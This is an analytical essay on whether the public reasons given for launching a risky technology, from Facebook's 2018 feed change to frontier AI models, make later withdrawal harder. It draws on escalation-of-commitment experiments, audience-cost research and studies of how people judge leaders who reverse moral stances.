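# How the reasons given for launching a risky technology affect its later withdrawal

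## What is being claimed, and how it could be tested

In January 2018 Facebook began ranking posts in its News Feed to put exchanges between friends and family first. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the aim was to strengthen users' bonds and improve their well-being. Facebook's own researchers later warned that the change was making the platform an angrier place, and Zuckerberg resisted some of the fixes they proposed, as Hagey and Horwitz reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*.

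Zuckerberg's statement was a launch justification, the public reason a company or government gives for putting a risky technology into use. Undoing the change would have been a safety rollback, which means withdrawing, restricting or changing a deployed technology to reduce harm. The question is whether giving the reason makes the rollback harder, even after accounting for revenue, user demand and legal pressure, which also keep products in place.

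In this report, "safety rollback" means cutting back a technology. The press often uses nearly the same phrase to mean the opposite, cutting back safety rules. For example, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Rolls Back Safety Protocols as It Waits to Find Out* is about an AI company loosening its own safety rules, and Boyle (2026), in *After Industry Request, OSHA Moves to Roll Back Ladder Safety Regulation*, covers a US workplace regulator's move to loosen a rule on ladders.

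Withdrawal can also be partial. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists five responses to a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) that turns out to be dangerous after release. The developer can block particular users, cap how often people use the model, filter or remove capabilities, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. All five only work if users reach the model through an interface the developer controls. Once people have downloaded the model, such restrictions are largely unenforceable, and what the developer said at launch has little effect on withdrawal.

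### Four premises

The claim that launch justifications make safety rollbacks harder rests on four premises:

1. A launch justification works as a public commitment.
2. A decision-maker who abandons it pays for doing so. This is the reversal cost: what the decision-maker loses by going back on a stated reason, apart from losing the product's own value.
3. The reversal cost is sometimes large enough to change the decision.
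4. AI labs face the same cost when they release frontier models.

Premise 1 is not obvious. A company that says "We are releasing this because it will help people" states a motive but does not promise to keep the product on sale. Audiences may hear a promise anyway, but that needs evidence. A stated reason can also favour withdrawal. Facebook's stated reason for its change was well-being, so once the researchers' warnings came in, that reason became an argument for undoing the change. A company can withdraw a product without abandoning its reason for launching it, and may then face no penalty for the reversal.

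Premise 2 has some theoretical support. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (2025) models an expert who has made a forecast and then receives evidence against it. She considers both which outcome is now more likely and how the market that sets her pay will judge a revision. In the model, an able expert follows the newer evidence, while a less able one sometimes repeats her first forecast even though her own evidence conflicts with it, presumably to look like someone whose evidence agreed all along. But the market in this model penalizes an expert for changing her mind, whatever reason she gave for her first forecast. Similarly, a company that launched a product without explanation would probably still look foolish when withdrawing it. The claim therefore rests only on the part of the embarrassment that varies with the justification given for the launch.

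Premise 4 has the same problem. O'Brien and colleagues list reputational, financial and legal risks as separate disincentives to correcting a deployed model. Only the reputational risk could count as reversal cost, and even that combines a lab's embarrassment at having released something dangerous with its embarrassment at contradicting itself.

AI labs will have their reasons on record, because European Commission rules require developers to state in their reports on a model why they went ahead with deployment, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The same paper says that developers who still find the risk unacceptable after adding safeguards should add more, halt deployment or recall the model. A justification in a technical report attracts much less attention than a chief executive's public post, though, and the two may not commit a lab to the same degree.

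### When the reversal cost changes the outcome

Premise 3 does most of the work, and a simple rule makes it precise. Suppose the decision-maker can put everything on one scale, such as money. Let H be the harm that withdrawal would avoid, V the value lost along with the product, and R the reversal cost. The decision-maker withdraws the product when

H > V + R.

Suppose H = 100 and V = 80. If R is 10, the right-hand side is 90 and the product is withdrawn. If R is 30, the right-hand side is 110 and the product stays, although neither the product nor the harm has changed. R changes the outcome only when H lies between V and V + R, so Premise 3 is a claim about close cases. With H at 70, the product would stay even if R were zero, and with H at 200, it would be withdrawn whether R were 10 or 30.

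H is the harm that the decision-maker counts. If a company counts only 70 of the 100 units of harm because the rest falls on strangers, it keeps the product even without a reversal cost. An outsider who saw all 100 units might wrongly attribute this to pride or consistency.

A higher reversal cost, R, can also lead a decision-maker to restrict a product instead of withdrawing it. Suppose Facebook, or anyone else, could impose a restriction that avoids 40 units of harm, loses 35 units of value and contradicts nothing in the launch justification, for a net gain of 5. Full withdrawal yields a net gain of 10 when R is 10, so the decision-maker prefers it. When R is 30, full withdrawal yields a net loss of 10, so the decision-maker prefers the restriction, which leaves 60 units of harm in place. Someone who only recorded whether the company acted would miss this effect.

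*Owning What Can Quit* (2026) derives almost the same inequality for a different problem, in which a journal's editors may resign in protest at a policy. The journal's owner gains G from the policy and loses reputation worth L when the editors leave. If the owner reverses the policy in time, it recovers a share ρ of that reputation but gives up G and bears a separate loss K. The owner does better by reversing when ρL > G + K, where K takes the place of R in the rule above.

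K includes commitments to incoming editors, which would be awkward to break whatever the owner had said in public. It also includes what editors at the owner's other titles would infer from seeing the owner back down. That inference is closer to a reversal cost, but editors could draw it even if the owner had given no reason for the policy. The model supports the form of the rule but does not show whether justifications add anything to it.

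### Why the claim is hard to prove

The main difficulty is that V and R tend to rise together. Companies are likely to save their grandest public reasons for the products they expect to matter most. A persuasive reason also attracts users and revenue, and other firms start to build on the product. Imagine two products that each do 100 units of harm. One had a modest launch and is worth 40 to its maker, while the other was launched with a speech about human progress and is worth 110. Even with R set at zero for both, only the first would be withdrawn, and anyone comparing them would conclude that speeches make products hard to withdraw. *Owning What Can Quit* supports this point, since in its model owners reverse a policy only where their gain from it is small relative to the reputation at stake.

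Facebook's change has this problem too, because internal documents show that the company also wanted to halt a decline in comments and other engagement.

Cases where V and R conflict are more informative. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. Going back on these public commitments plausibly served the companies' business. A pledge to pause is not a launch justification, so this hardly refutes the claim, but it suggests that what a lab loses by contradicting itself in public can be small compared with commercial value.

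Sunk cost is easy to confuse with reversal cost. A sunk cost is money already spent that nobody can recover, such as the bill for training a model. Keeping or withdrawing the product doesn't change it, so it doesn't belong in the rule, though it often influences people's decisions. A reversal cost is a future cost that the decision-maker incurs only by reversing, and a perfectly rational decision-maker would count it.

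Technical lock-in also lies in the future but has a different origin. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes how infrastructure and supply chains become costly to change once built. That cost belongs in V. One way to separate the three is to imagine that the company had launched without giving a reason and built the same business. The training bill and the lock-in would be just as large, but the part of R that comes from the stated reason would disappear.

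Lock-in is half of a well-known problem in technology policy, the Collingridge dilemma. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, argued in 1980 that people can control a technology most easily when they know least about it. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Croy (1996) recounts his example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed the car's design, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Today the pollution is obvious, but so much else depends on the car that change is hard. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that early on nobody can tell how much of it is worth buying. *If Innovation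 in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) applies the dilemma to AI and adds that Collingridge did not think it insurmountable. The dilemma arises whatever reasons were given at launch. An old product with millions of users would be hard to withdraw even without a famous launch speech, so such a case is weak evidence that the reasons given at launch make withdrawal harder.

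User dependence can have the same effect without much hardware. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgements of 272 experts, quotes one respondent who describes overreliance on AI as silent, self-reinforcing and "extremely difficult to reverse once institutionalized". That account does not depend on what developers said at launch. Competition is another rival explanation, since a lab that withdraws a model may lose ground to labs that do not. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge treated competition as an obstacle separate from entrenchment, and he also listed dogmatism, the ways in which people with a stake in an established technology shield it from criticism. Dogmatism is the obstacle on his list most similar to the reversal cost, but a company can be dogmatic about a product it never justified to anyone.

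### Two labs and one flaw

Suppose two labs release the same model on the same day, with the same price, customers and contracts. One lab says it has a moral duty to put the model in users' hands, and the other calls the release a 90-day trial. In the sixth week, researchers find a serious flaw in the model. H and V are the same for both labs, so if the lab that spoke of duty is slower to withdraw, the only possible cause is the difference in what the labs said. With H = 100 and V = 80, the lab that spoke of duty might face an R of 30 and the other an R of 10.

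Even in this simple case, the labs differ in more than their reasons, because one of them also named an end date. A trial stops unless someone renews it, and that alone could explain the faster withdrawal. To separate the effect of the reason from that of the end date, one would want a third lab that spoke of duty and set a 90-day limit, and a fourth that gave a modest reason and set no limit.

The other problem is that customers are less likely to build a business on something labelled a trial. Outside a thought experiment, the two labs would therefore soon have different levels of reliance. Reliance here means users, customers or partners arranging their affairs on the expectation that the product will stay. The launch justification would then make withdrawal harder by raising V, even if no one at the lab cared about consistency. This effect of the justification is real, but its mechanism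 differs from the one in premise 2 and calls for a different remedy.

It is also unclear whether justifying a launch as a duty makes later withdrawal harder or easier. A lab that says it owes users the model can say, six weeks later, that it owes them protection from a flaw in it.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Internal records of the decision are the most direct evidence. Arguments about looking inconsistent would favour a reversal cost, while arguments about revenue or usage would favour V. Such records are rare and can still be ambiguous. For example, Hagey and Horwitz describe an April 2020 memo according to which Zuckerberg was unwilling to launch a fix if it reduced "meaningful social interactions" too much. That phrase referred both to the public reason for the 2018 change and to an internal score of user activity. If the records don't mention consistency, that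 proves little, since executives may not write down, or even notice, that they are defending their own earlier words.

Comparing similar products launched for different stated reasons would avoid the need to infer what decision-makers were thinking, but it is hard to establish which products are similar. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, finds that societies have managed risks more easily when they understood how the harm came about and could build precautions into equipment and bureaucratic routine. They have struggled with newly discovered causes of harm, risks that depend heavily on how people respond to an innovation, and diffuse, loosely defined capabilities. A general-purpose AI model plausibly has all three of these difficult features, while a faulty car part has none, so comparing their recalls would reveal almost nothing about launch justifications. A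 fair comparison would match products on type of risk as well as revenue, age and number of users.

Matching doesn't solve the problem that companies choose the reasons they give. A lab may call its release a trial because it already has doubts and is ready to withdraw it. Those doubts could then explain both the wording and a later withdrawal, even if the wording itself had no effect.

Experiments remove that problem because the researcher assigns the reason at random. Every participant could receive the same product, sales figures and report of harm. Half would first defend the launch in public as a duty and half as a test, and all would then decide whether to withdraw the product. Any difference between the groups beyond chance would come from the reason. But a volunteer has far less to lose than a chief executive, so researchers could learn from a laboratory experiment that R is above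 zero, but not whether it is 5 or 30 when V is 80. Psychologists have run many similar experiments on escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course of action because one chose or defended it earlier.

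## Why people defend a decision they have explained in public

Many later experiments on escalation of commitment copy the one in Staw's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976). Staw asked 240 business students to play the finance chief of a company with falling earnings. Some chose whether the consumer products or industrial products division would get $10 million for research and development, and wrote a short justification. The others read that a different executive had already chosen. All the students then saw five years of results in which either the chosen division recovered and the other kept losing money, or the reverse. Finally, they split another $20 million between the two divisions.

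Students who had picked the failing division themselves gave it about $13 million on average. In the other three conditions, the division chosen first got less than $10 million. The company's prospects did not depend on who had made the first choice, so Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, in which people spend more on a failing choice to show themselves or others that it was sensible.

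Later researchers have had mixed results with this set-up. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated it with 365 Polish speakers, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Who had made the first choice had no detectable effect (p = 0.83). Participants gave more to whichever division was doing well. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw.

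The effect also appears when people play for real money rather than imagine being an executive. In *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023), 51 people each played 100 rounds of a card game modelled on poker, for a small bonus of up to €7.80. At each stage they could pay to see another card or drop out. In half the rounds, the computer had placed the first bets. Participants were more likely to keep betting after their own bets than after the computer's, when their chances of losing were taken into account.

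People also tend to choose what they already like, so a person responsible for a project may stick with it because they prefer it. In *Preference-based escalation*, Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009) found that preference explained the whole effect of responsibility. Participants who had not made the first choice but happened to agree with it reinvested about as much as those who had made it. A 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues, as described in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, found only a small effect of preference, too weak to account for the effect of responsibility. The card-game researchers measured preferences in two further experiments and found that responsibility still mattered after they controlled for preference.

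### Choosing and explaining

Unlike the others, Staw's responsible students made a choice and justified it. Either the choice or the justification could have produced the extra spending. The difference matters for companies launching a product, because they all choose to launch but only some give a grand reason for it.

Bobocel and Meyer (1994), in *Escalating Commitment to a Failing Course of Action*, separated the effects of making a choice from those of justifying it. In their laboratory experiment, some participants made a choice without justifying it, while others justified their choice privately or publicly. Participants escalated their commitment only when they had also justified their choice. Whether they did so in public or in private made no significant difference.

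Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the claim about launch justifications. It supports only half of the claim, because giving a reason seems to matter whether or not it is given in public. If that is right, an internal memo explaining why a model should go on sale could commit its writer to that decision about as firmly as a speech. Embarrassment would also explain little of the effect, since nobody else can catch a person contradicting a private note. Perhaps people dislike contradicting themselves even when unobserved, or perhaps writing out the case for a choice makes them believe in it more.

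This finding supports only tentative conclusions because it comes from one experiment, reported in four pages. The lack of a significant difference between public and private justification does not show that their effects are equally strong. A laboratory audience also puts less pressure on people than the reporters, investors and users who hear a chief executive explain a launch.

Białek and colleagues failed to replicate Staw's result after leaving out the written justification he had asked for. They omitted it because Staw's hypothesis did not mention it and because writing one might help participants remember the material. This gives some support to Bobocel and Meyer, since if they are right, the omission removed the cause of the effect. But the replication also took place in another language, more than four decades later, with participants recruited partly through social media, so the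 missing justification is only one possible reason it failed.

In the card game, however, players kept betting on their own earlier choices although the task never required them to give a reason. Justification therefore can't be necessary for escalation in general. It may strengthen an existing tendency, which would be enough to support the claim about launches, but Bobocel and Meyer's result would then support a weaker conclusion than the one they drew.

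### Executives and failing products

A product launch resembles the cases in this report more closely than a research budget does. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) gave senior executives a new product to launch and later showed them that it was failing. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) reports that between 45% and 100% of the executives kept the product, depending on the condition. In the control condition, 27 of 41 dropped it. Twenty academic experts saw the financial information for the second decision, whether to keep or drop the product, and all chose to drop it.

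The 2006 experiment was designed to find out why. Its 142 participants, about two-thirds MBA students and the rest mid-level managers, considered an improved truck valve that would require $2.5 million of new machinery. Those in the high-involvement group decided on the launch themselves, were told that success would probably put them on the fast track to senior management, and then managed the product. Those in the low-involvement group gave anonymous opinions to a boss who made the decision, then spent the next two years on another project.

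Participants then learned that market share was far below the forecast because of a production problem that nobody could fix, and that the expected value of continuing was well below the cash the company was certain to get by selling the equipment. The researchers excluded 12 participants who had not favoured the launch, or whose forecasts implied that they would not have. Of the other 130 participants, 68 (52%) kept the product.

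Biyalogorsky and colleagues measured what participants believed before and after the news. Those who had started with a high opinion of the product judged its disappointing market share more positively than the figures warranted. Participants also tended to give a factor less weight after bad news about it. This happened in both groups, and involvement made no detectable difference to how people revised their beliefs. The researchers concluded that people can escalate without having made the original decision, and that clinging to early optimism is the main cause.

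The first conclusion is well supported, but the second goes slightly beyond the evidence. Involvement significantly raised the odds of keeping the product before the researchers controlled for beliefs. Afterwards the effect was no longer significant (p = 0.12), mainly because the estimate had become less precise. The estimate itself fell only from 0.85 to 0.80 on the log-odds scale. Taken at face value, 0.80 means that involvement more than doubled the odds among people with the same beliefs. The experiment therefore shows that beliefs matter a great deal, but leaves open how much personal involvement adds.

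In the rule H > V + R, distorted beliefs lower the harm that the decision-maker counts (H) but don't change the reversal cost (R). An executive who explains away bad news may therefore keep the product even if nobody remembers what she said at launch. In that case, the launch justification is a result of her optimism, and it delays withdrawal only if writing or repeating it made her more optimistic.

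This can happen even when executives do not avoid bad news. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) ran three experiments on people who had received negative feedback about an earlier decision and found no bias in the information they looked for, contrary to a widely cited study from 1987. Everyone in the valve experiment also received the bad news, but they weighed it in a distorted way. Executives could therefore commission honest research on a product's harms, read all of it, and still underrate the findings.

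### Explaining before a decision and after it

People think differently about a decision depending on whether they learn before or after making it that they will have to account for it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger showed this in 1989. They asked participants for their views on contested political questions and told some of them that they would have to justify those views to someone else.

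Participants who learned before stating their views that they would have to explain them to a listener, and who did not know the listener's politics, became more self-critical. They considered more sides of the question and tried to anticipate objections. Those who learned beforehand and knew the listener's politics tended to shift their views towards the listener's. Participants who learned only after stating their views mostly came up with arguments for what they had already said.

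A company usually writes its justification for a launch after it has decided, or nearly decided, to go ahead. Its executives are then like those of Tetlock's participants who had already committed themselves, and each interview or hearing gives them another chance to repeat the case for the product. An executive who had to explain the reasons to a critical reader before deciding might think about them differently. However, Tetlock's participants gave political opinions, and none had received evidence that their view was doing damage, so applying the findings to failing products is an inference.

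People who defend a decision can still consider its drawbacks. When Biyalogorsky and colleagues asked 44 students to explain why the valve company should or should not launch, those in the high-involvement condition gave more arguments for their own position and fewer against it. But they also gave more arguments that explicitly weighed the advantages against the drawbacks.

### What makes stopping easier

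Testing remedies can help identify causes, because a remedy should work only if it removes something that was keeping people committed. Boulding and colleagues tried five decision aids on their executives. Giving them better information did little, as did having them commit at launch to a stopping rule of their own. The two aids that worked best were having them commit at launch to a rule fixed in advance and bringing in a new person to decide whether to stop or continue. Bringing in a new person was slightly more effective, but no aid reduced commitment to the level in the control condition.

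Better information probably failed to help because executives interpreted it in light of their early optimism. Some executives ignored rules they had written themselves, as Biyalogorsky and colleagues recount. Someone who wrote a rule can easily decide that it does not apply to the case at hand, and an optimist may set a threshold that is easy to meet. A rule set by someone else makes both less likely, and it relies on a sales figure or some other measurement rather than on the executive's current opinion.

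A new decision-maker helps for a different reason. She has no earlier choice to defend and, ideally, no earlier opinion of the product. The valve experiment suggests the opinion matters more, because participants in the low-involvement group who had liked the product at the start behaved much like those who had launched it. Promoting a deputy who spent two years praising a product may therefore change very little.

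*Vicarious entrapment* suggests that the problem extends to successors. In its four experiments, new decision-makers who felt even loosely connected to the person they replaced tended to continue that person's failing course. A summary in the magazine *strategy+business* gives a shared birthday as an example of such a connection. A successor inside the same company normally shares far more with her predecessor, including their employer's public statements about the product. In a test within a working organisation, Dunegan found conditional support for separating responsibility for the first decision from responsibility for later ones.

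Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several other methods in *Deescalation Strategies*. The most effective were making a bad outcome less threatening to the decision-maker, setting minimum targets that would trigger a change of policy if missed, and judging people on how they decided instead of on how things turned out. The first and last fit self-justification well, because someone who won't be blamed for a failure has less need to deny it. The effectiveness of minimum targets is harder to reconcile with the executives who ignored their own rules, unless such targets work only when someone enforces them.

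The advice to judge people on how they decide now looks doubtful. Other researchers later tested it in two experiments. The first stayed as close to the original study as possible, and the second used a stronger manipulation and a larger sample. Neither found any effect of accountability for the process or for the outcome. Managers should probably not rely on process accountability to stop escalation.

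A smaller intervention, planning in advance to stop and deliberate at a critical point, has some support. In three experiments by Doerflinger and colleagues (2017), one with a standard escalation scenario and two with a card game, such a plan made participants less likely to stick with a failing course. The plan did not specify what they should decide. AI labs have tried their own fixed rules, which a later section discusses.

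### Losses that look recoverable

Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk, is a serious alternative to the self-justification explanation. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional unit of loss hurts less than the one before. This makes them willing to gamble to escape a loss even at bad odds, whether or not they have ever explained their decision to anyone.

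Suppose a company has spent $64 million on a product. If it withdraws now, it loses the $64 million for certain. If it continues, it has a one-in-four chance of breaking even and a three-in-four chance of losing $100 million in total. The expected loss from continuing is $75 million, so the company should withdraw. But suppose the pain its executive feels grows with the square root of the loss, a simple way to model each extra million hurting less than the last. Withdrawing then causes √64 = 8 units of pain and continuing causes an expected 0.75 × √100 = 7.5, so the executive continues.

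A newcomer who treats the $64 million as gone loses nothing by withdrawing. Continuing offers her a one-in-four chance of recovering $64 million and a three-in-four chance of losing another $36 million. On the same square-root scale, the expected pleasure is 2 and the expected pain is 4.5, so she withdraws. Prospect theory can thus explain why bringing in a new decision-maker helps, without reference to pride, consistency or public statements.

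The evidence does not settle whether self-justification or prospect theory better explains escalation. Morgan and Hansen (2006), in *Escalating Commitment To Failing Financial Decisions*, argue that earlier researchers confused responsibility with differences in how they had framed the options. Once Morgan and Hansen removed those differences, prospect theory predicted escalation better than self-justification did. In the third card-game experiment of *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, describing outcomes as losses made people more likely to keep betting, and so did being responsible for the earlier bets. The same paper reviews a 1995 study in which groups of three played financial vice-presidents. That study also found both effects, and responsibility mattered more when the outcomes appeared as losses.

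The two explanations can both be true, and publicly justifying a launch might contribute to the second, prospect theory. If a lab announces that its model will transform medicine, its executives may take that promise as their reference point and see a modestly useful product as a loss to be recovered. None of these experiments tested that. If justifications don't have this effect, any persistence that prospect theory explains would also occur after a launch for which the lab gave no public reasons.

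### When persisting makes sense

Some of what researchers call escalation may be sensible. Early results are noisy, and a manager with good grounds for optimism should not abandon a product after the first bad quarter. In Staw's scenario, a student could reasonably think that the struggling division needed the money more. Biyalogorsky and colleagues note that earlier experiments often failed to show participants that continuing was a bad bet. Their own participants had the figures, and even so, more than half chose an option that was plainly worse for the company.

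Participants in the high-involvement group knew that a successful product would probably speed their promotion. A manager in that position may gain from a gamble that her employer should refuse. A company could have this incentive problem even if no one in it were irrational or attached to a stated reason.

Quitting too early is also a mistake. In the card game, players were more likely to stay in too long when they were responsible for the earlier bets, and more likely to drop out of rounds worth playing when they were not. An outsider reviewing an AI model might withdraw a useful one for the same reason. However, the benefit of responsibility did not make up for its harm. Players also bet more readily after their own earlier choices than after optimal choices made by an algorithm, which suggests that they were not simply following better bets.

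### From wasted money to danger

Nearly all these experiments concern money. Participants can at worst waste a fictional company's budget or lose a few euros, while a company that keeps a dangerous product on the market may injure people who never agreed to the risk. That danger could make executives quicker to withdraw a product, because the case for stopping is much stronger, or slower, because admitting that they have hurt people is far worse than admitting that they launched an unprofitable product. The second possibility is consistent with Simonson and Staw's finding that people abandon a failing decision more easily when a bad outcome threatens them less.

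Białek and colleagues cite research on doctors who continued a treatment that was not working, although they would not have started it on another patient with identical symptoms. The doctors persisted even though the patient bore the consequences. This evidence is only suggestive here, because the doctors were following a decision about one patient rather than defending a reason they had given to the public.

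Participants in the experiments also have to decide at a fixed moment, either how to divide $20 million or whether to keep a valve or sell the machinery. In practice, a product usually stays on the market until someone proposes removing it, so an executive who would withdraw it if asked may never be asked. Laboratory figures such as the 52% who kept the valve could therefore understate how often companies keep harmful products, though the difference would have little to do with what the companies said at launch.

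## What audiences punish when a leader abandons a stated reason

Bobocel and Meyer found no significant difference between private and public justification, but other people can punish a speaker for dropping a reason only if it was public. Political scientists call that punishment an audience cost, the support a leader loses by publicly committing to something and then backing down.

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) made the idea prominent. It models an international crisis as a war of attrition, in which leaders repeatedly choose whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. In the model, the leader with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down. Leaders can exploit this, because other countries find a threat easier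 to believe if abandoning it would hurt the leader who made it.

Fearon distinguished audience costs from the loss of whatever the two countries were disputing. A leader who backs down suffers that loss however far the crisis has escalated. In the rule H > V + R, it resembles V, the value lost when the product is withdrawn, and the audience cost is one part of R.

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) used a survey experiment on more than 1,000 Americans to measure how much approval a president loses by not carrying out a threat. Participants read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version the US president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In the other the president threatened to use force but did nothing as the invasion continued. Any difference in approval therefore came from the broken threat. *Backing Out or Backing In?*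 (Levy, McKoy and colleagues), which later extended the experiment, reports that the broken threat lowered approval by 16 percentage points and that 72% of Tomz's respondents attributed their disapproval to the president "saying one thing and doing another".

Trager, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, objects that Tomz did not compare the 16-point loss with the political damage of going to war, which keeping the threat would have required. Without that comparison, it is hard to judge whether the loss is large. A company must likewise weigh the embarrassment of withdrawing a product against the consequences of keeping it. Tomz's participants also read about the threat and the retreat within a few minutes of each other, so they could hardly overlook the contradiction, as people outside a survey can.

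### Vague threats and real crises

In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for audience costs in real crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any. One reason is that leaders avoid clear commitments, warning of grave consequences without naming a time, place or response. If they later retreat, they can say that the opponent's action was not the kind they had in mind, or that a minor gesture, such as boycotting the Olympics, carried out the threat.

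Snyder and Borghard also argue that the public cares more about the results of a policy than about whether the leader's words and deeds match. They found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for an empty threat to use it. In the few cases where audience costs seemed to matter, the public already wanted a hard line and had pressed the leader to make the threat. The public would probably have resented a retreat in those cases even if the leader had made no threat.

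Product withdrawals raise the same difficulty. Users who love a product will be angry when the company withdraws it, and some will quote the launch speech in their complaints. If they would have been just as angry without the speech, their anger belongs in V.

The historical record may not show the largest audience costs, though, because leaders who expect severe punishment for not carrying out a threat may never make one. Snyder and Borghard accept that leaders avoid reckless bluffs, but they think the main reason is that empty threats are bad policy.

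Companies may be less careful than presidents about what they say in public. A president who issues a clear ultimatum could face a war within days, while a company that gives a stirring reason for a launch gets attention and customers at once and faces any consequences later, if at all. But many launch justifications are at least as vague as a diplomatic warning. "We want to bring people together" fits almost any version of a social network, so a company that withdraws one feature barely contradicts its stated reason.

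### Citing new information

The president in Tomz's experiment backed down without explanation. A company that withdraws a technology for safety reasons can usually point to evidence of harm it did not have at launch, and such new evidence seems to matter a great deal. In a 2012 experiment by Levendusky and Horowitz, 39% of participants approved of a president who threatened force and then backed down citing new information, compared with 33% for one who stayed out from the start. Levy and colleagues, who report these figures, add that the difference was not statistically significant. The new information therefore seems to have removed the penalty for backing down but did not clearly earn the president credit.

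In 2014, Levy and colleagues got a stronger result from 2,226 people they recruited online. They also tested the opposite reversal, in which a president promises to stay out of a conflict and then sends troops.

| What the president first said | What the president then did | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| Would use force | Stayed out | 29% |
| Would use force | Stayed out, citing new information | 65% |
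| Would use force | Used force | 53% |
| Would stay out | Used force | 41% |
| Would stay out | Used force, citing new information | 51% |

The president lost 22 points for backing down from a threat, but a president who backed down with new information did 14 points better than one who had never made a threat. The president lost only 12 points for breaking a promise to stay out. An AI lab that drops a commitment to pause, as Anthropic did, is in roughly the same position as the president who broke that promise, because it had also said it would hold back. Levy and colleagues suggest that participants may have heard the promise as "not for now", which would make the reversal seem less contradictory. That fits Snyder and Borghard's point about vague commitments.

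The explanation in these experiments was unusually good. Participants read that the president had new information and that military experts agreed with the change of course. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues tested the information and the experts' agreement separately, and each reduced the penalty, the information slightly more. But participants had no reason to doubt either, since both came from the researchers, whereas a company has to persuade people that its evidence is real and new. If reporters discover that its own staff had warned of the flaw before launch, saying "we have learned something" amounts to admitting that the company didn't heed the warning.

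Researchers who repeated Levy and colleagues' experiment concluded in *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* that inconsistency may matter less than scholars have claimed, or may matter only in some periods or contexts.

### Moral and practical reasons

In *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?*, Kreps, Laurin and Merritt (2017) studied a situation closer to a product launch than a threat of war is. They asked whether audiences judge a leader's change of mind differently when the leader first took a moral stance rather than a practical one, and ran 15 studies with 5,552 participants in total.

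Fradera (2018), in *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance*, describes one of these studies, in which nearly 800 participants read about a member of Congress who took a position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage. The politician justified the position either morally, as "a matter of justice", or practically, by citing the cost of changing government systems. Participants rated the politician, learned that he or she had since switched sides for moral or practical reasons, and rated the politician again.

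Participants saw politicians who switched from a moral stance as more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support than those who switched from a practical one. Participants who agreed with the new position were only slightly more forgiving. Kreps and colleagues found the same pattern with business leaders, in scenarios about choosing an environmentally friendly supply system and using sex to sell products.

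The results across all 15 studies were less uniform, as Fritz, in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, sets out:

| Judgement of leaders who began with a moral stance | Studies testing it | Significant effect | Effect in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hypocritical | 15 | 11 | 15 |
| Less effective | 15 | 5 | 14 |
| Less worthy of support | 5 | 3 | 4 |

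The hypocrisy finding is solid, and pooling the studies also supported the other two findings, although the effects were modest. Support is the most important measure of what a leader loses by reversing, because people can think a chief executive is a hypocrite and still buy the product. However, only five studies measured support.

Kreps and colleagues also looked for explanations that would soften the judgement, and two showed some promise. The leader could describe a personally transformative experience, such as spending time with a prisoner on death row, or could blame outside circumstances instead of admitting to a change of opinion. Both made the leader look more courageous but no less hypocritical. A press release carried by Medical Xpress (2017) adds that audiences did not see leaders who gave these explanations as less effective or less worthy of support. Adams reports in *U professor's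 study illustrates risks for a leader who changes mind* that blaming outside circumstances worked less well.

Appealing to the original value did not help. In one scenario, a politician who had supported the death penalty as a matter of justice came to oppose it, also as a matter of justice, because courts sometimes convict innocent people. Participants still saw the politician as hypocritical. The lab imagined earlier could face the same reaction if it presents both the release and the withdrawal as a duty to its users. Its position is somewhat better than the politician's, since it can keep its belief that people should have such a model and say only that this one is faulty. But the leaders in Kreps and colleagues' scenarios changed their view of the issue itself, so the scenarios don't show whether audiences would accept that distinction.

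Some evidence also comes from real elections. Fritz describes a 2007 study by the political scientist Margit Tavits of 23 democracies over 40 years. She concluded that voters do not mind when parties shift position on pragmatic issues, mainly economic ones, but judge shifts on matters of principle more harshly. Tavits compared types of issues, whereas Kreps and colleagues varied the reasons for a position. A company can choose its reasons more freely than its issues. If it sells weapons, the public may treat the subject as one of principle even if the company talks only about price.

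### Certainty and surprise

Audiences may be reacting to surprise rather than morality. Jacob Teeny, Jaroth Lanzalotta and Richard Petty suspected that people punish broken moral stances because they expect such stances to last and are surprised when they don't. Kellogg Insight's *The Surprising Role of … Surprise … in Hypocrisy* (2023) describes their experiments. In one, a man who firmly or mildly preferred chocolate ice cream served vanilla at a party. Participants found his choice more surprising and more hypocritical when his preference was firm, although the choice had nothing to do with morality.

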